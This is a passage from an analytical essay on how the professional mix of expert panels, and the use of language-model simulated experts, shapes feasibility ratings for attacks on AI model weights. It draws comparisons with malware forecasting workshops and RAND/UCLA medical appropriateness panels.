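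The real dependence is probably greater, because colleagues read the same reports and share assumptions. The ransomware study also took its attacker classes from RAND. If the same few people overestimated the capabilities of OC3 groups, several studies could repeat the error and seem to support one another.

Repeat participants also have advantages. They already know how to fill in the forms, and if they answer the same question a year later, an organizer can see whether opinions have changed, knowing that new members didn't cause the difference. An organizer who wants the benefits of both repeat and new participants could keep a few members, recruit new people for the other places, and publish how many had served on earlier panels.

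### Language models as stand-ins

Language models need no clearance or employer's permission, so they are a tempting substitute for experts who cannot take part. Lorenz and Fritz put the ransomware questions to panels of five simulated experts, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for one panel and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for another. Each simulated expert received a persona (a short description of a job and background to adopt), gave estimates with reasons, received a summary of the whole panel's answers, and then revised its own. The GPT-5.1 panel took about 11 minutes and cost about $11.

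The five personas were a defensive specialist, a malware analyst from an antivirus lab, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst who had worked in intelligence, and a compliance officer. None was an offensive operator or an insider-threat specialist. Lorenz and Fritz adapted the personas from the ransomware study, in which Murray and colleagues ran their own simulated panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

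The results suggest that adding the missing professions wouldn't achieve much, though it would be easy, since a persona is only a few sentences of text. Lorenz and Fritz measured how far the estimates differed when they changed only the persona or only the model.

| What changed | Average difference in the first round | Average difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, with the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
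| Model, with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The choice of model mattered twice as much as the persona before feedback and almost nine times as much after it. The researchers also repeated the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", personas who reasoned carefully about probability but had no particular security background. The estimates changed by only 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1, whereas the two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average. A simulated panel with varied personas may therefore provide close to a single opinion.

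These comparisons cover only two models, and newer ones have since replaced both. Lorenz and Fritz tested three others (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Llama-4 Maverick), but only on predicting benchmark scores. No one asked the personas about bribery or bugging, where a former spy's persona might produce more distinctive answers than it does on ransomware.

The choice of model mattered even more when the answer was a quantity instead of a probability. The ransomware study's worksheet gave a baseline of ten criminal groups before AI. For the most capable AI considered, the median estimate was 30 groups among the human experts, 27 in the GPT-5.1 panel, and 175 in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel.

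Simulated experts have also done well in some tests. The probability estimates from the simulated panel run by Murray and colleagues were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Lorenz and Fritz had simulated experts predict how well AI agents had scored on three security benchmarks, given other agents' scores, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically off by only about five percentage points. This tested the predictions against known answers, but a model can make them by comparing published scores and descriptions, and no such list exists for attempts to bribe AI researchers.

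A model playing a former intelligence analyst can draw only on what it learned from published text, while some human experts remember secret operations. The model can imitate how such people write, which might make it harder to notice that the panel lacks anyone with that experience.

Simulated experts could also match a human panel and still share the bias that refusals introduce. The human answers on ransomware came from the nine people, out of 43 invited, who agreed to take part. If those nine were more worried than the rest, a simulated panel that matched them would overstate the group's concern just as much.

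Simulated experts may be more useful before a human panel meets, because an organizer could use them to find ambiguous questions for a few dollars and fix them before taking up the time of people who were hard to recruit. One ransomware question asked for the average ransom but didn't make clear whether to count victims who paid nothing. The worksheet gave an average payment of $550,000 for victims who paid and listed the share who paid as 30 percent. The human panel answered for paying victims only, but four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. Feedback made this worse in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, where the one simulated expert that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started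 within 6 percent of $550,000.

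## How the mix of raters changes the score

A panel's average rating is each profession's average multiplied by its share of the panel, added up over all the professions. If defenders fill 70 percent of the seats and average 2, and operators fill the other 30 percent and average 4, the panel averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. An organizer who changes the shares changes the score, even if nobody changes an opinion. (These ratings are invented, as are all the others in the worked examples below.)

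### One seat can move a countermeasure

Suppose ten experts rate eavesdropping by OC2 attackers. Eight say 1 and two say 3, so the average is 1.4, which rounds to 1. If the organizer replaces one of the eight with someone who says 3, the average is 1.6, which rounds to 2. RAND counts a route once it scores above 1, so this one replacement moves the countermeasures from SL3 down to SL2, and many more companies would be expected to have them. Yet if each rating stands for the middle of its range, the panel's probability estimate rises only from 18 percent to 22 percent.

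Replacing one rater with another changes the panel's average by the difference between their ratings divided by the number of raters. On a panel of 10, swapping raters who differ by two points moves the average by 0.2. Because scores are rounded to whole numbers, this would change about one score in five if the unrounded averages were spread evenly. On a panel of 20, swapping raters who differ by one point would change about one score in 20.

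RAND set the scores by judgment instead of calculating an exact average, so nobody outside the project can tell which published scores would have changed if one rater had been replaced. The number of raters on each side could have had more or less influence than it would in an average.

*Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that covers this range. It gives a group of *m* like-minded people a weight of *m* raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and higher powers bring the result closer to majority rule. With a power of 2, the groups of eight and two get weights of 64 and 4, and the score is about 1.1. After the swap it is about 1.3. Both scores round to 1, which would also be the median in both cases.

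Following the majority makes the score more stable, but it discards the panel's best information if the two people who gave a 3 are the only raters who have ever planted a microphone.

### Yes-or-no ratings magnify small differences

The mix of raters matters even more if experts answer yes or no, as in one of the two descriptions by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because the score then depends only on the share who say yes.

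Suppose human intelligence specialists think a certain approach to an employee has a 55 percent chance of success, and everyone else thinks it has a 45 percent chance. On RAND's 2024 scale they would all answer 3, so the score would be 3 whatever the mix. But if the question is whether the approach would probably work, every specialist says yes and everyone else says no. On a panel of 20, 15 percent say yes if three members are specialists, and 85 percent if 17 are. If up to 20 percent saying yes scored 1, up to 40 percent scored 2, and so on (an invented conversion), the first panel would score 1 and the second 5.

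The 2026 team also used the ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compared how capable the experts thought attackers were with how well they thought the defenses worked. The team used these scores to find security levels that looked too weak or too strong, and adjusted the final benchmarks accordingly. Because the same experts rated both attackers and defenses, the mix of raters could affect both sides of the comparison.

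For example, suppose intelligence officers give an attack a 4 and the defense against it a 2, while software engineers give the attack a 2 and the defense a 4. If the gap is the attack rating minus the defense rating, it is +2 for the officers and −2 for the engineers. On a panel of ten, replacing one engineer with an officer raises the attack's average rating by 0.2 but raises the gap by 0.4. The paper reports only that the two figures were compared, so the actual calculation may have been different.

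### Each route has its own panel

A study's list of participants shows who rated a particular route only if everyone rated it. In 2024, most experts commented on a minority of the routes. A profession's share of the ratings for a route is its share of the panel multiplied by its response rate for that route, divided by the whole panel's response rate for that route.

A panel might have ten software engineers and two intelligence officers. All ten engineers rate password cracking, but neither officer does. Only two engineers rate bugging, along with both officers, so the officers supply half of the bugging ratings despite being a sixth of the panel. If every engineer would give bugging a 1 and both officers would give it a 3, the four ratings average 2. Ratings from all twelve people would average 1.3, which rounds to 1.

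The score of 2 may well be the better one, because the eight engineers who didn't answer may have known that they had nothing useful to add. A reader can't tell whether that was the reason. Some of the differences between routes in RAND's table could be due to different people answering.

How an author counts experts who say nothing about a tentative score can also change the result. Suppose the tentative score is 1, seven experts agree with it and say nothing, and three object and say 3. An author who averages only the comments gets 3. One who counts silence as agreement gets 1.6, which rounds to 2. If the seven had been silent because they knew nothing about the route, averaging only the comments would be right. In its account of the method, RAND doesn't explain how it treated silence.

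### What twenty raters are worth

Adding raters should make the average score more accurate, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But people who trained together, read the same reports and worked on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging reduces those errors much less.

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. A rater's error is the rating minus the correct answer. Suppose that errors average zero, that each rater's errors have the same variance *v* (a measure of how widely they spread), and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

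The variance of the average of *n* ratings is the sum of *n* variances, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*, all divided by *n*². That simplifies to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For *m* raters with unrelated errors, the variance would be *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

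This result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called the upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With 20 raters and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. The first ten raters are worth 2.7, so the second ten add less than a third of one independent rater. No matter how many people the organizer recruits from the same pool, the panel will never be worth more than 1 / *r* independent raters, which is 3.3 here. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) also found this surprising and wrote *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to explain the intuition behind it.

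Recruiting from different pools helps much more. Suppose the 20 raters come from two professions, ten from each, and errors correlate at 0.3 within a profession but not between professions. Each group of ten is equivalent to 10 / 3.7, or 2.7, independent raters. Because the two groups count equally and their errors are unrelated, the panel is equivalent to the sum, 5.4. With four professions and five raters from each, each group is equivalent to 5 / 2.2, or 2.3, independent raters, and the panel to 9.1.

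| How the 20 raters are grouped | Worth, if groups' errors are unrelated | Worth, if groups' errors correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two groups of 10 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Four groups of 5 | 9.1 | 5.4 |

The last column shows that even a slight correlation between the professions, which could arise if everyone on the panel has read the same few incident reports, removes much of the benefit of having four of them. Groups whose errors tend to run in opposite directions help even more than groups whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of −0.1 between them, two groups of ten are equivalent to 7.4 independent raters.

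### How strongly experts' errors are related

Nobody knows the right value of *r* for ratings of model theft, because measuring errors requires knowing the correct answers. In other fields, experts' judgments can be very highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

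These figures shouldn't go straight into the formula because they measure how closely the judgments agree, and experts who are all nearly right will agree closely without sharing any error. But the figures show that experts with similar training and information often have very similar opinions, which is a reason to doubt that *r* is close to zero.

Broomell and Budescu also modeled what makes experts agree. In their model, each expert sees the same clues, gives each some weight, and makes some random mistakes. Experts' judgments correlate more strongly when they weight the clues alike, but the correlation between the clues matters most. If two experts each rely on a single, different clue and make no random mistakes, their judgments correlate exactly as strongly as the two clues do.

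An organizer who chooses people by job title could easily overlook that they share sources. A defender may judge the danger of bribery from news stories about spies, and an AI researcher from warnings at company security briefings. If the people who wrote the briefings had read the same stories, the panel has two professions but little more than one source. Such a panel needs someone like a former intelligence recruiter, who remembers actual refusals and so adds a clue that isn't in the stories. The model doesn't cover the recruiter, because it assumes that everyone can see every clue.

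### When more professions don't help

The calculation above assumed that errors average out to zero, but they don't if every profession is biased in the same direction. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives a general formula in which, for a fixed quantity, a crowd's expected squared error is the square of its average bias plus the variance of its average estimate. Adding professions reduces the variance but does not reduce a bias they all share.

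Suppose a single rater is typically off by one point. Replacing 20 raters from one profession with five from each of four unrelated professions cuts the panel's typical error from 0.58 points to 0.33. But if all four professions also overrate the attack by half a point, perhaps because they have all heard the same frightening story, the typical error falls only from 0.76 to 0.60.

The calculation also assumed that every profession knows the route equally well. Suppose one of the four groups knows little about it, and its members' errors are typically twice as large as everyone else's. The panel is then worth 5.2 independent raters instead of 9.1. The other 15 people alone would be worth 6.8, so the panel would do better without the fourth group. Under these assumptions, including an equally weighted group makes the panel less accurate when its members' typical error is more than about one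 and a half times that of the others.

The organizer could also keep the group but give it a quarter of the weight of each other group. The panel would then be worth 7.4, which is better than either alternative. But choosing that weight requires some idea of how large each profession's errors are.

### Accuracy in small panels, variety in large ones

An organizer may have to choose between accurate people who think alike and less accurate people who make different mistakes. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) worked out how the best choice depends on the size of the group. Their model has two types of forecasters. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors are more closely related to each other's than to those of the other type. The group's forecast is a simple average, and the best group has the smallest expected squared error.

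Research has found that the more accurate type of rater should make up most of a small group, but that a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members share less error, even if they are individually less accurate.

Each rater's error has an individual part and a part shared by all raters of the same type. Averaging over more raters shrinks the individual part toward zero, but adding more raters of the same type doesn't reduce the shared part. In a panel of three, individual errors are still large, so it helps to choose raters who make small ones. In a panel of 100, individual errors have nearly averaged out, and almost all the remaining error is what raters of each type have in common.

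Suppose a panel is rating an attack that uses microphones hidden in offices, and the candidates are retired officers from one intelligence service and physical security testers from many companies. An officer's errors have a variance of 1, and any two officers' errors have a covariance (the part they share) of 0.5. The testers are less accurate, with an error variance of 2, but any two testers' errors have a covariance of only 0.3. Officers' errors are unrelated to testers' errors.

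| Panel size | Best number of officers | Best number of testers | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 38 | 62 | 0.20 |

A single officer is twice as good as a single tester by this measure. But 20 testers have a lower expected squared error (0.39) than 20 officers (0.53), and the best mixture has a lower error than either group.

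RAND's panels of 32 and 20 people look large enough for variety among the raters to matter more than their individual accuracy. But if only three or four people commented on an attack route, their individual accuracy mattered most. The same study can therefore need a varied panel for the routes that everyone rates and a few excellent specialists for the routes that few people rate.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) allowed for biased forecasters and found that diversity can still make up for lower accuracy in large groups. Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, in *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, varied the makeup of real groups and found that the benefit of diversity depended on group size. However, Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding experts brought diminishing returns. The largest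 improvement came from keeping only the experts who did well individually, which an organizer can do only with some way of identifying them.

A more basic limitation of these models is that everyone estimates the whole answer. Heidari and colleagues, who built on Lamberson and Page's model, say theirs is for tasks that can't be split into specialized parts. A feasibility rating can be split, at least partly, so it is better to ask a defender and an operator each about the part they know than to average their guesses about the whole attack.

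Heidari and colleagues also examined whether a team that picks its own new members would arrive at the best mix. In their model, teams wanted accurate forecasts but disliked disagreement. Some teams improved but stopped short of the best mix. Others started out lopsided and became more so, because the majority preferred to add people like themselves. In one example, which used a rule that strongly favored the majority's opinion, this happened even though disagreement had a weight of only 2.5 percent in the team's preferences. The model wasn't a test of real experts, but it suggests that an organizer who relies on panelists to recommend colleagues should decide on the mix beforehand.

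### Counting people or counting professions

The organizer has to decide how much each rating counts. If every person counts equally, a profession's influence depends on how many of its members were invited and how many accepted. The organizer can instead average the ratings within each profession and then average those results, so that each profession counts equally.

The 2026 panel had 20 people in nine areas of expertise. If each person counts equally, each has 5 percent of the weight. If each area counts equally, each area has 11 percent, which the only supply chain expert would hold alone and the four security engineers would split, leaving them less than 3 percent each.

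Suppose the four people who were each the only rater in their area (supply chain attacks, radio-frequency attacks, AI research and AI safety) rate an attack 3, and the other 16 rate it 1. The average over people is 1.4, which rounds to 1, but the average over areas is 1.9, which rounds to 2. Under the 2024 rule, changing how the same ratings are averaged would therefore move the countermeasures to a different security level.

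Which method is more accurate depends largely on how much error people in the same area share. The next table applies the earlier calculation to the actual sizes of the nine areas, assuming that everyone is equally well informed and that errors in different areas are unrelated.

| Correlation of errors within an area | Worth of the panel, counting people equally | Worth of the panel, counting areas equally |
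|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 9.3 | 10.6 |

Counting areas equally wastes much of the panel if raters' errors are independent, because four people get 44 percent of the weight. It makes more sense if colleagues share most of their errors, since four security engineers then provide little more information than one. When the correlation between colleagues' errors is 0.3, counting areas equally and counting raters equally are almost equally accurate, so an organizer who prefers one method for its accuracy needs a reason to believe the correlation is higher or lower than that.

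If the organizer drew the panel at random from everyone who knows the subject, each person should count equally, because larger professions are meant to have more influence. If the organizer invited each profession because it notices things the others miss, a profession's influence shouldn't depend on how many of its members were available. Neither argument justifies giving an AI safety researcher the same weight as a supply chain specialist on a question about tampered hardware.

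Counting professions equally also requires deciding what a profession is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed security engineering, security leadership and security product management separately. Those three areas would have a third of the weight under the paper's nine headings, but only a seventh if the organizer merged them into one. In economic forecasting, Shi, Su and Xie (2020) avoid labels by grouping forecasters by their past errors and giving roughly equal weights within each group. A panel on stolen model weights has no record of past errors, so the organizer has to use judgment to define the professions.

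Counting areas equally can reduce the influence of the specialists it was meant to help, depending on how the areas are divided. An organizer might use this method to keep a panel full of security engineers from outvoting the human intelligence specialists. In 2026, the three human intelligence specialists made up 15 percent of the panel, and counting the nine areas equally would have cut their weight to 11 percent.

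## What happened when panels of different makeup judged the same question

Researchers have sometimes asked two panels the same question, or divided one panel into groups afterward and compared their answers. Only one of these comparisons concerns hacking, and it is based on seven people's answers. Most of the others come from medicine, where RAND began running panels of doctors in the 1980s and where later research has occasionally shown whether the doctors were right.

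### Two groups and one question about malware

Murray and colleagues split the few experts at their malware workshop into two groups. They roughly balanced the groups by employer, separating people from the same organization and including both public- and private-sector experts in each group.

The experts imagined a crime group that had tricked its way into a large American company by email and now needed working malware. Their baseline was a 25 percent chance of success without AI, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study. They estimated the chance if the criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular hacking exercise but nothing harder. The five exercises ranged from one that the fastest human team had solved in seven minutes to one that had taken five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write an estimate,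 five minutes to discuss it within their own group, and two and a half minutes to revise.

| Fastest human time for the exercise | Group A, first estimate | Group B, first estimate | Group A, final estimate | Group B, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 42% | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 27% | 42% | 28% |
| About 2 hours | 40% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| About 4 hours | 52% | 34% | 58% | 33% |
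| 5.5 hours | 70% | 38% | 72% | 38% |

These figures are averages of the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' final estimates differ by 16.6 percentage points on average, mostly because of the two hardest exercises. Group A thought that a model that could solve the hardest one would nearly triple the criminals' chance of success, while Group B thought it would raise the chance by about half. On RAND's feasibility scale, Group A's 72 percent would be a 4 and Group B's 38 percent would be a 2.

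Both groups doubted the skills of ordinary criminals but disagreed about how much AI would help them. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could do difficult technical work would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder exercises came close to real malware development. Group B thought the exercises were unrealistic because each poses one isolated problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected ones. It thought few people know how to use a model effectively for such work, so ordinary criminals would struggle.

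The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives Group A some support, because AI greatly improved participants' chances of getting into the internal network. But the participants weren't writing malware, and Group B's doubt about whether ordinary criminals could use a model well is still untested.

### Did the members differ, or the discussions?

The gap could have come from who was in each group or from what the members said to one another. On the second exercise, before anyone had discussed it, Group A's first estimates averaged 43 percent and Group B's averaged 27 percent, and every estimate in Group A was higher than every estimate in Group B. Discussing the exercise can't have caused this gap, and narrowed it slightly.

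By then, however, both groups had already discussed the first exercise. Only their first estimates for that exercise came before any discussion, and they differ much less than the table suggests. Group B's average of 42 percent includes the expert who began at 75 percent and later dropped to 30. The other two members said 25 and 25.5 percent, about five points below Group A's average. The first exercise was also so easy that people had little to disagree about. Two members of Group A remarked that the criminals probably already had the necessary skills.

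The split could also be due to luck. There are 35 ways to divide seven people into groups of four and three, and only two completely separate the higher estimates from the lower ones. If Murray and colleagues had assigned people at random and the first discussion had changed nobody's mind, a split this clean on the second exercise would happen about 6 percent of the time. That is rare enough to suspect that the first discussion had some effect, but it is far from proof.

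The comparison is weaker for the last three exercises, because two of the seven people have no answers for them. That leaves three people in Group A and two in Group B. If five people are split at random into groups of three and two, the group of two will have either the two lowest or the two highest estimates one time in five.

Discussion changed some estimates. On the fourth exercise, one member of Group A went from 40 to 55 percent, and the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 points. On the fifth, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had given them reason to think more about whether the exercise resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. That comment came with a first estimate, made before the group talked again, so its earlier conversations were already affecting what its members wrote. Five people are too few for a confident conclusion, but the most natural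 account is that the groups began somewhat apart and discussion moved them further apart.

Nobody outside the project can tell whether profession contributed to the difference between the groups. Murray and colleagues published the participants' names and their numbered answers, but didn't match names to answers or say which group had more people with offensive experience. Group B's members also gave no written reasons for their answers in the first two exercises, so there is no written explanation of why they started lower on the second.

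The experts may have been answering different questions. They asked how good the company's defenses were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Two groups with identical experience would give different estimates if one assumed strong defenses and the other weak ones.

The gap also affects research that uses human experts as a standard. Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panel using GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by only 5.0 points on average. Since the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, the simulated panel must have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points, and it would have looked like a much worse imitation of human judgment if only Group B had met.

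### How RAND's medical panels work

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method in the 1980s for judging which patients should have a given medical procedure. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, explain that clinical trials often don't exist or don't cover the wide variety of patients doctors see. The method therefore combines the available research with the judgment of a panel, traditionally of nine doctors.

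The panelists rate hundreds or thousands of "indications", each a detailed description of a type of patient. A rating of 1 means the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. Panelists first read a review of the research and rate the indications on their own. They then meet for a day or two, see how their ratings compare with everyone else's, discuss the disagreements and rate again, but they don't have to reach agreement. If the median is 7 or higher and the panelists don't disagree too much, the procedure counts as appropriate for that type of patient.

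The doctors' task is quite similar to rating attack routes. They imagine an average patient, physician and hospital, much as RAND's security experts imagined an average technology company. They must also extend their knowledge to cases no study has covered. But they receive a summary of the evidence before they start, and they are instructed to ignore what the procedure costs, whereas an attack rating includes whether the attacker would accept the cost.

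Medical researchers have also published more detail. A Swiss panel on back surgery, for example, published online how many of its nine panelists chose each rating. For one type of patient, the ratings ranged from 5 to 9. Medical researchers have also regrouped raters by profession to look for differences, which nobody outside RAND can do with its attack ratings.

### Doctors favor the procedures they perform

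*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that RAND held in 1990 and 1991 on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel combined medical doctors with chiropractors, who perform the procedure, and the other had only chiropractors.

The all-chiropractic panel was more likely than the mixed panel to call an indication for spinal manipulation appropriate, though both panels were more likely to call an indication inappropriate than appropriate. The all-chiropractic panel rated 1,570 indications, according to Shekelle, Adams and colleagues (1992), in *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*.

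*The Appropriateness of Chiropractic Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back-Pain* (Shekelle, 1995) applied the ratings of a mixed panel and a panel of chiropractors to the same office records, ten from each of eight chiropractors. The care was appropriate in 38 percent of cases by the mixed panel's standards and 74 percent by the chiropractors'. The two sets of ratings agreed on only 48 percent of the cases. This was a small pilot study in one area, and five of the 13 eligible chiropractors declined to take part, but refusals can't explain the gap because both panels' standards were applied to the same records.

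It is less clear that the panels' makeup caused the difference. There was only one panel of each kind, and they met about a year apart. As in the malware workshop, each panel had its own discussion, and a persuasive member could have swayed just one of them.

In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) avoided this problem by dividing one panel into two groups after it had finished its ratings. Nine doctors had rated how appropriate surgery was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Three were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation, and six came from other specialties. All nine were on the same panel, so separate discussions can't explain a difference between the two groups.

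| What the panel rated | Number of indications | Average of the three surgeons | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether surgery is appropriate | 782 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Whether surgery is necessary | 221 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

("Necessary" is the stricter judgment, meaning that it would be wrong for a doctor not to offer the operation.)

Herrin and colleagues used final ratings, so these figures leave out any differences the doctors had already settled in discussion. The surgeons also agreed with their own professional societies' guidelines more than the other panelists did. Those societies are in effect single-profession panels, and Herrin and colleagues thought the split within RAND's panel explained why its ratings differed so much from the societies' recommendations.

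The effect looks modest when translated into attack ratings. Replacing the whole panel with nine surgeons who rated like these three would have raised the average appropriateness rating from about 4.7 to 5.1. That shift of 0.4 on a nine-point scale is comparable to 0.2 on a five-point scale, which would change about one rounded score in five. For necessity, the same replacement would change about one in three. But these are averages over hundreds of indications, and the surgeons may have differed from their colleagues much more on some than on others.

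Other panels show the same tendency. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, doctors in related specialties rate it lower, and primary care doctors rate it lowest. They also cite a 1992 comparison by Leape and colleagues in which doctors from a single discipline approved more indications than a mixed panel did, as in Coulter's comparison.

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared people within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Hutchings and Raine too found that doctors tend to favor procedures they perform. Apart from specialty, they found little general evidence about how participants' characteristics affect judgments. Panels from different countries, for instance, showed no clear pattern.

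Doctors may favor their own procedures for several reasons, and these results don't distinguish between them. A surgeon earns a living from surgery, but has also seen patients recover after it and knows which ones tend to do well. People who believe in an operation may also be more likely to learn how to do it. Any of these could produce a high rating, so the rating alone doesn't show that the surgeon is biased, and the primary care doctor might be the one who is wrong.

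### Panels of the same makeup also differ

To tell whether a panel's makeup affects its judgments, researchers need to know how much panels of the same makeup differ. Fitch and colleagues describe a test in which researchers randomly assigned experts nominated by medical societies to three panels for each of two procedures. The panels on coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, agreed well about when it was appropriate and extremely well about when it was necessary. The three panels on hysterectomy agreed less, and Fitch and colleagues call the method's reliability there "less than adequate", although other methods did no better.

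Fitch and colleagues conjecture that panels are most consistent when they have solid research to reason from. If they are right, panels judging the theft of model weights should be less consistent than panels judging heart surgery. Replacing a weight-theft panel with another from the same professions might change some scores as much as adding a new profession would.

Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describe the same test more favorably. They emphasize that the panels' ratings varied much less than the decisions of doctors acting on their own, and say that extreme variation doesn't occur when researchers follow the method properly. This doesn't contradict Fitch and colleagues, because panels can vary far less than individual doctors and still vary too much for one panel's score to settle a close case.

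Close cases are common enough to cause trouble. In 1996, a Spanish panel on heart procedures met again to consider about 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 indications, such as a healthier patient qualifying for surgery when a sicker one didn't. Most were borderline, and one or two panelists could have moved them into another category by slightly changing their ratings. RAND's cutoff between 1 and 2 for attack routes has the same weakness.

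Sometimes a very different set of people gives nearly the same answers. In one study, 1,058 American internists, family doctors and cardiologists rated the use of a heart imaging procedure in 20 common situations after a heart attack. Their median rating was within one point of a nine-member expert panel's in 17 of them. Lorenz and Fritz found a similar result for a panel on sea level. Counting its experts equally gave about the same median for 2050 under strong warming as the panel's published result, which gave more weight to experts who had done better on test questions.

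### Which panel was right

The evidence so far shows that panels differ, but not which ones are more accurate. In medicine, though, a clinical trial may eventually answer the question the panels judged.

RAND's first panel on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, met in 1984, when only one randomized trial of the operation existed. Six more followed over the next 14 years. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998) compared the panel's ratings with the new results, which confirmed the ratings for 44 indications and refuted none.

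That record is impressive for people who had so little evidence, and it is a reason to hesitate before dismissing expert panels. But those 44 indications covered about 30 percent of the operations doctors had performed, so the trials didn't test most of the practice. Shekelle and colleagues also checked only one panel's ratings, so their study can't show whether a panel of different doctors would have done worse.

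Another experiment compared groups on something close to accuracy, their agreement with research evidence. Researchers set up 16 groups to rate treatments for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. Some contained only general practitioners, and others combined them with specialists. Across 192 scenarios, the groups' conclusions matched the evidence 51 percent of the time. The groups of general practitioners did better than the mixed groups, and giving a group a summary of the research also helped.

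Adding specialists did not bring the groups closer to the research, which counts against the idea that a wider mix of professions always improves a panel. The specialists may have given too much weight to their own experience. They may also have known of good reasons to doubt the published studies, in which case a panel that matched the research would not necessarily be right. Hutchings and Raine prefer mixed panels because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions. That is a sensible reason, but it does not show that mixed panels are more accurate.

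### What a discussion can leave out

A mixed panel has an advantage only if its members share what they know, and they may not do so even in a discussion. In the malware workshop, one group came up with a good argument for high estimates, the other came up with a good argument for low ones, and each settled around its own argument. If everyone had been in one room, both arguments might have come up, or the first person to speak might have persuaded the rest.

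A panel is more likely to discuss a fact that many members know than one that only a single member knows. Suppose nine panelists are discussing bribery, and each has a 20 percent chance of mentioning any relevant fact they know before time runs out. If all nine have read about a famous spy case, there is an 87 percent chance that someone mentions it. If only one of them, a former recruiter, knows how often engineers refuse bribes, the chance that the others hear about it is 20 percent, and lower still if the recruiter is unsure whether the information is secret. Even though the recruiter was invited for knowledge like this, the panel will probably spend its time on the spy case.

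More time would help, but panels on stolen weights and secrets have many ratings to make. The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has 44 routes and five attacker classes, which makes 220 possible ratings. At five minutes each, as in the malware workshop, they would take more than 18 hours, and the San Francisco workshop lasted two days and also covered other topics.

RAND's medical method avoids some of this by having everyone rate alone first and by not requiring agreement. Coulter and colleagues think panels that push for consensus, like those the US National Institutes of Health used to settle medical controversies, may be more vulnerable to dominant members. But a private first rating protects only the number. If a panelist writes down a 2 and doesn't explain why, the others learn only that somebody disagrees.

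### How far this applies to stolen weights

The malware workshop is the closest match to RAND's attack ratings because it had security experts estimate a criminal attacker's probability of success. Its result is a good reason not to assume that a second panel, recruited the same way, would give the same scores as the first. The workshop had too few people to show how large the difference would be. It also covered only one technical step, and experts who disagree about malware might agree about bribery, or disagree about it for different reasons.

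The medical results come from many more panels, but surgeons rating an operation decide whether it is worth doing, while offensive operators rating an attack estimate whether it would work. No one has tested whether operators, like surgeons, give high ratings to what they do themselves when they judge routes to model weights. The exercise studied by Holm and colleagues suggests the opposite, since the people who overestimated the attackers there were probably defenders.

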